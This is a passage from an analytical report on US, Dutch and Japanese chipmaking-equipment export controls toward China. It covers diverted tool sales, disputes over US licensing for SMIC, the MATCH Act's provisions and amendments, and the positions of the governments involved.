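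ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.2 billion worth of goods and services to blacklisted Chinese companies in 2024, more than three times as much as in 2022. If these sales had instead fallen by 56 percent, as the American toolmakers' did, they would have been at most about $600 million. The difference of $3.6 billion is a rough estimate of diverted trade, and probably too high, because the blacklist grew during those years. It is a little under a tenth of what the five big toolmakers sold to China in 2024, so aligning Dutch and Japanese controls with American ones would affect a small part of that trade, but one that includes much of what the controls are aimed at.

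If Japan and the Netherlands had matched the American rules, their controls would also have had the same gaps. Huawei-linked factories such as SwaySure could buy most American machines until December 2024. Matching the American rule of October 2022 would not have stopped sales of immersion scanners either. Fuller explains that the rule used the same constant in its resolution formula as the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it covered none of these scanners. Japan and the Netherlands controlled them before the United States effectively did.

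### Did loose American licensing let SMIC through?

In November 2023, Fuller, who teaches at Copenhagen Business School, blamed the US government more than its allies. He called the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro a direct result of loose American licensing.

Fuller's argument rests on what happened after the October 2022 rules. A source close to the American toolmakers told him that the Commerce Department was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical limits. Applied Materials' and Lam Research's sales to China fell for nearly three quarters, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023. SMIC ordered machines for its older factories that only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use. Separate vendors, one of them next to SMIC's Beijing factory, bought spare parts for Shanghai. Fuller contrasts this with the memory maker YMTC, which the department treated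 much more strictly after blacklisting it, so Washington could evidently be strict when it wanted to.

The phone is poor evidence for Fuller's argument. SMIC was already selling simpler 7 nm chips by July 2022, so licences granted after October 2022 can't have given it that ability. The licences may well have helped SMIC make more chips, and the misleading orders Fuller describes could have mattered earlier, since SMIC had been on the blacklist since 2020.

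Later evidence supports Fuller on the licensing, since the Commerce Department granted one toolmaker five times as many licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates as it refused. The Select Committee on the CCP thinks the licensed equipment was very likely not advanced, but this only partly answers Fuller, who thinks SMIC transferred equipment it had ordered for older factories.

His forecast has held up less well. He expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing to eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. American sales to blacklisted companies had fallen by more than half by 2024, but SMIC still moved on to the denser N+3 process. One reason is that American companies were still supplying Huawei-linked factories that hadn't yet been blacklisted. Another is that SMIC could still get Dutch and Japanese machines and have them serviced.

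American lawmakers stress the second reason. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) describes the problem as allied companies selling equipment that American companies may not. This is clearly right for scanners, since there are no American scanners to license. For etch and deposition equipment, Fuller's explanation seems better up to 2023, and the gaps in allied controls seem to matter more after that. A 7 nm line needs both scanners and etch machines, so either government could probably have slowed SMIC a good deal by being stricter with its own companies.

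### What the MATCH Act would add

The MATCH Act is the clearest list of what American lawmakers think is missing. Republicans and Democrats introduced it together in April 2026, and the original text is in U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). It had four main parts:

- A countrywide ban on immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would end the licensed sales of the NXT:1980i to factories that make older chips. The original ban also named cryogenic etch machines, tools for depositing cobalt, and the tools that make vertical connections through a die, which HBM needs.
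- A ban on supplying almost anything to factories that make advanced chips or have ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC. It would apply to Chinese toolmakers too, and so would cut off the Japanese components in China's own immersion scanner. Existing factories of foreign companies would be exempt.
- A licence requirement for servicing those factories, which the government would by default refuse. The definition of servicing includes software updates, training and remote advice.
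- A deadline of 150 days for allied governments to adopt equivalent rules. If they didn't, the United States would have to apply its own to their machines. The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

The deadline could lead to stockpiling, as in 2023. At its 2024 rate, ASML would deliver about 37 immersion scanners to China in 150 days and almost 60 in 240. The drafters saw this risk and require officials who want the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

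China could reach its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month with 25 to 72 immersion scanners, and it seems to have 343. For the next few years, the MATCH Act's limits on servicing and on etch and deposition machines would therefore probably affect AI chips more than its ban on new scanners. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee that approved the bill, said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but that would be true of a country that had none.

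Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected to the first version of the bill, and its sponsors then removed many of the restrictions, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped cryogenic etch and left immersion scanners as the only machines under a countrywide ban. Dropping cryogenic etch makes little difference to AI processors, because chipmakers use it mainly for flash memory. The tools for vertical connections must have left the countrywide ban as well, but CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, would still lose access to them because it is one of the five named companies.

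The House committee approved the amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Negotiators later softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned outright (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Since the original text already provided for licences, the change presumably concerns the default refusal. If so, much of the bill's effect would depend on how the Commerce Department handles applications, which Fuller complained about in 2023.

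In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and negotiators want to finish this one before 20 December.

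### Who wants what

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach into other countries. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell. He lobbied in Washington in June. The Dutch parliament has since written to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)), and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it, Faisal reports.

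The Dutch government has tightened its own controls twice since 2023, so this opposition doesn't mean that it wants to relax them. It objects to a foreign deadline and to losing the power to decide case by case, though money also matters.

The Japanese government's position is clearer from its actions than from its public statements. It has matched the Dutch limits on scanners and measuring equipment but not the American ban on supplying advanced factories. Such a ban would reduce Tokyo Electron's sales and could lead China to retaliate.

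ASML, which could lose nearly all of its business in China, objects that the bill would mostly help its future Chinese competitors.

American toolmakers have mixed interests. They would gain if Tokyo Electron also lost the customers they have already lost. Applied Materials helped to fund Reinsch and colleagues, who argue against rules that only the United States imposes. That is in effect an argument for matching rules in other countries. But American toolmakers lose when matching rules come with new bans on products they can still sell. Lam, for example, makes cryogenic etch machines, so the amendment helped it as well as its foreign competitors.

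The Chinese government denounced the plan to add the bills to the defence act, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its objection is little evidence of how much the controls hurt, because it would have reason to object to a weak rule too.

### Could the two countries go their own way?

The Netherlands and Japan can be stricter than the United States whenever they like, as they were on immersion scanners for a few months in 2023, but they can be more lenient only as far as the US government tolerates it.

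The United States has several legal ways to control Dutch and Japanese machines. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 would reach nearly every modern machine if Washington withdrew the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan. If the Dutch government removed the NXT:1980i scanner from its control list, the rule on American content that covered it in 2023 would apply again, at least for advanced factories. The United States can also restrict components. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and the MATCH Act mentions limiting the use of essential American parts as a way to enforce its rules.

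The "no allied controls" case is therefore not very realistic. If the Dutch government had licensed EUV scanners for China, the US government would probably have tried to stop the deliveries through Cymer. Repealing the Dutch rule on the NXT:1980i would also change little for SMIC's advanced factories.

ASML would almost certainly obey an American order, since about 80 percent of its sales are outside China and many depend on American customers and parts. The United States has not used its full powers, although it has complained for years about Dutch and Japanese servicing. One reason may be that it needs ASML, whose EUV scanners are used to make Nvidia's chips. Jetten argues that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe. The United States also needs Dutch and Japanese officials to check shipments and answer questions about customers,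 and they would do this less willingly if compelled.

Both governments have used this discretion. The Dutch government left the NXT:1980i off its list for a year, and neither country has banned sales of ordinary machines to advanced factories or stopped its companies from servicing them. These are the main differences between present policy and full alignment, and they are Dutch and Japanese choices, even if the United States could have overruled them.

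CoCom was the body through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom, finds that its list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. This is a reason to doubt that overruling the Dutch and Japanese governments would work for long. The comparison is weaker for scanners than for most goods, because two countries make all the good ones and ASML can hardly ship one unnoticed. It fits etch machines and spare parts better, because many companies sell them and enforcement depends on governments wanting to enforce the rules.
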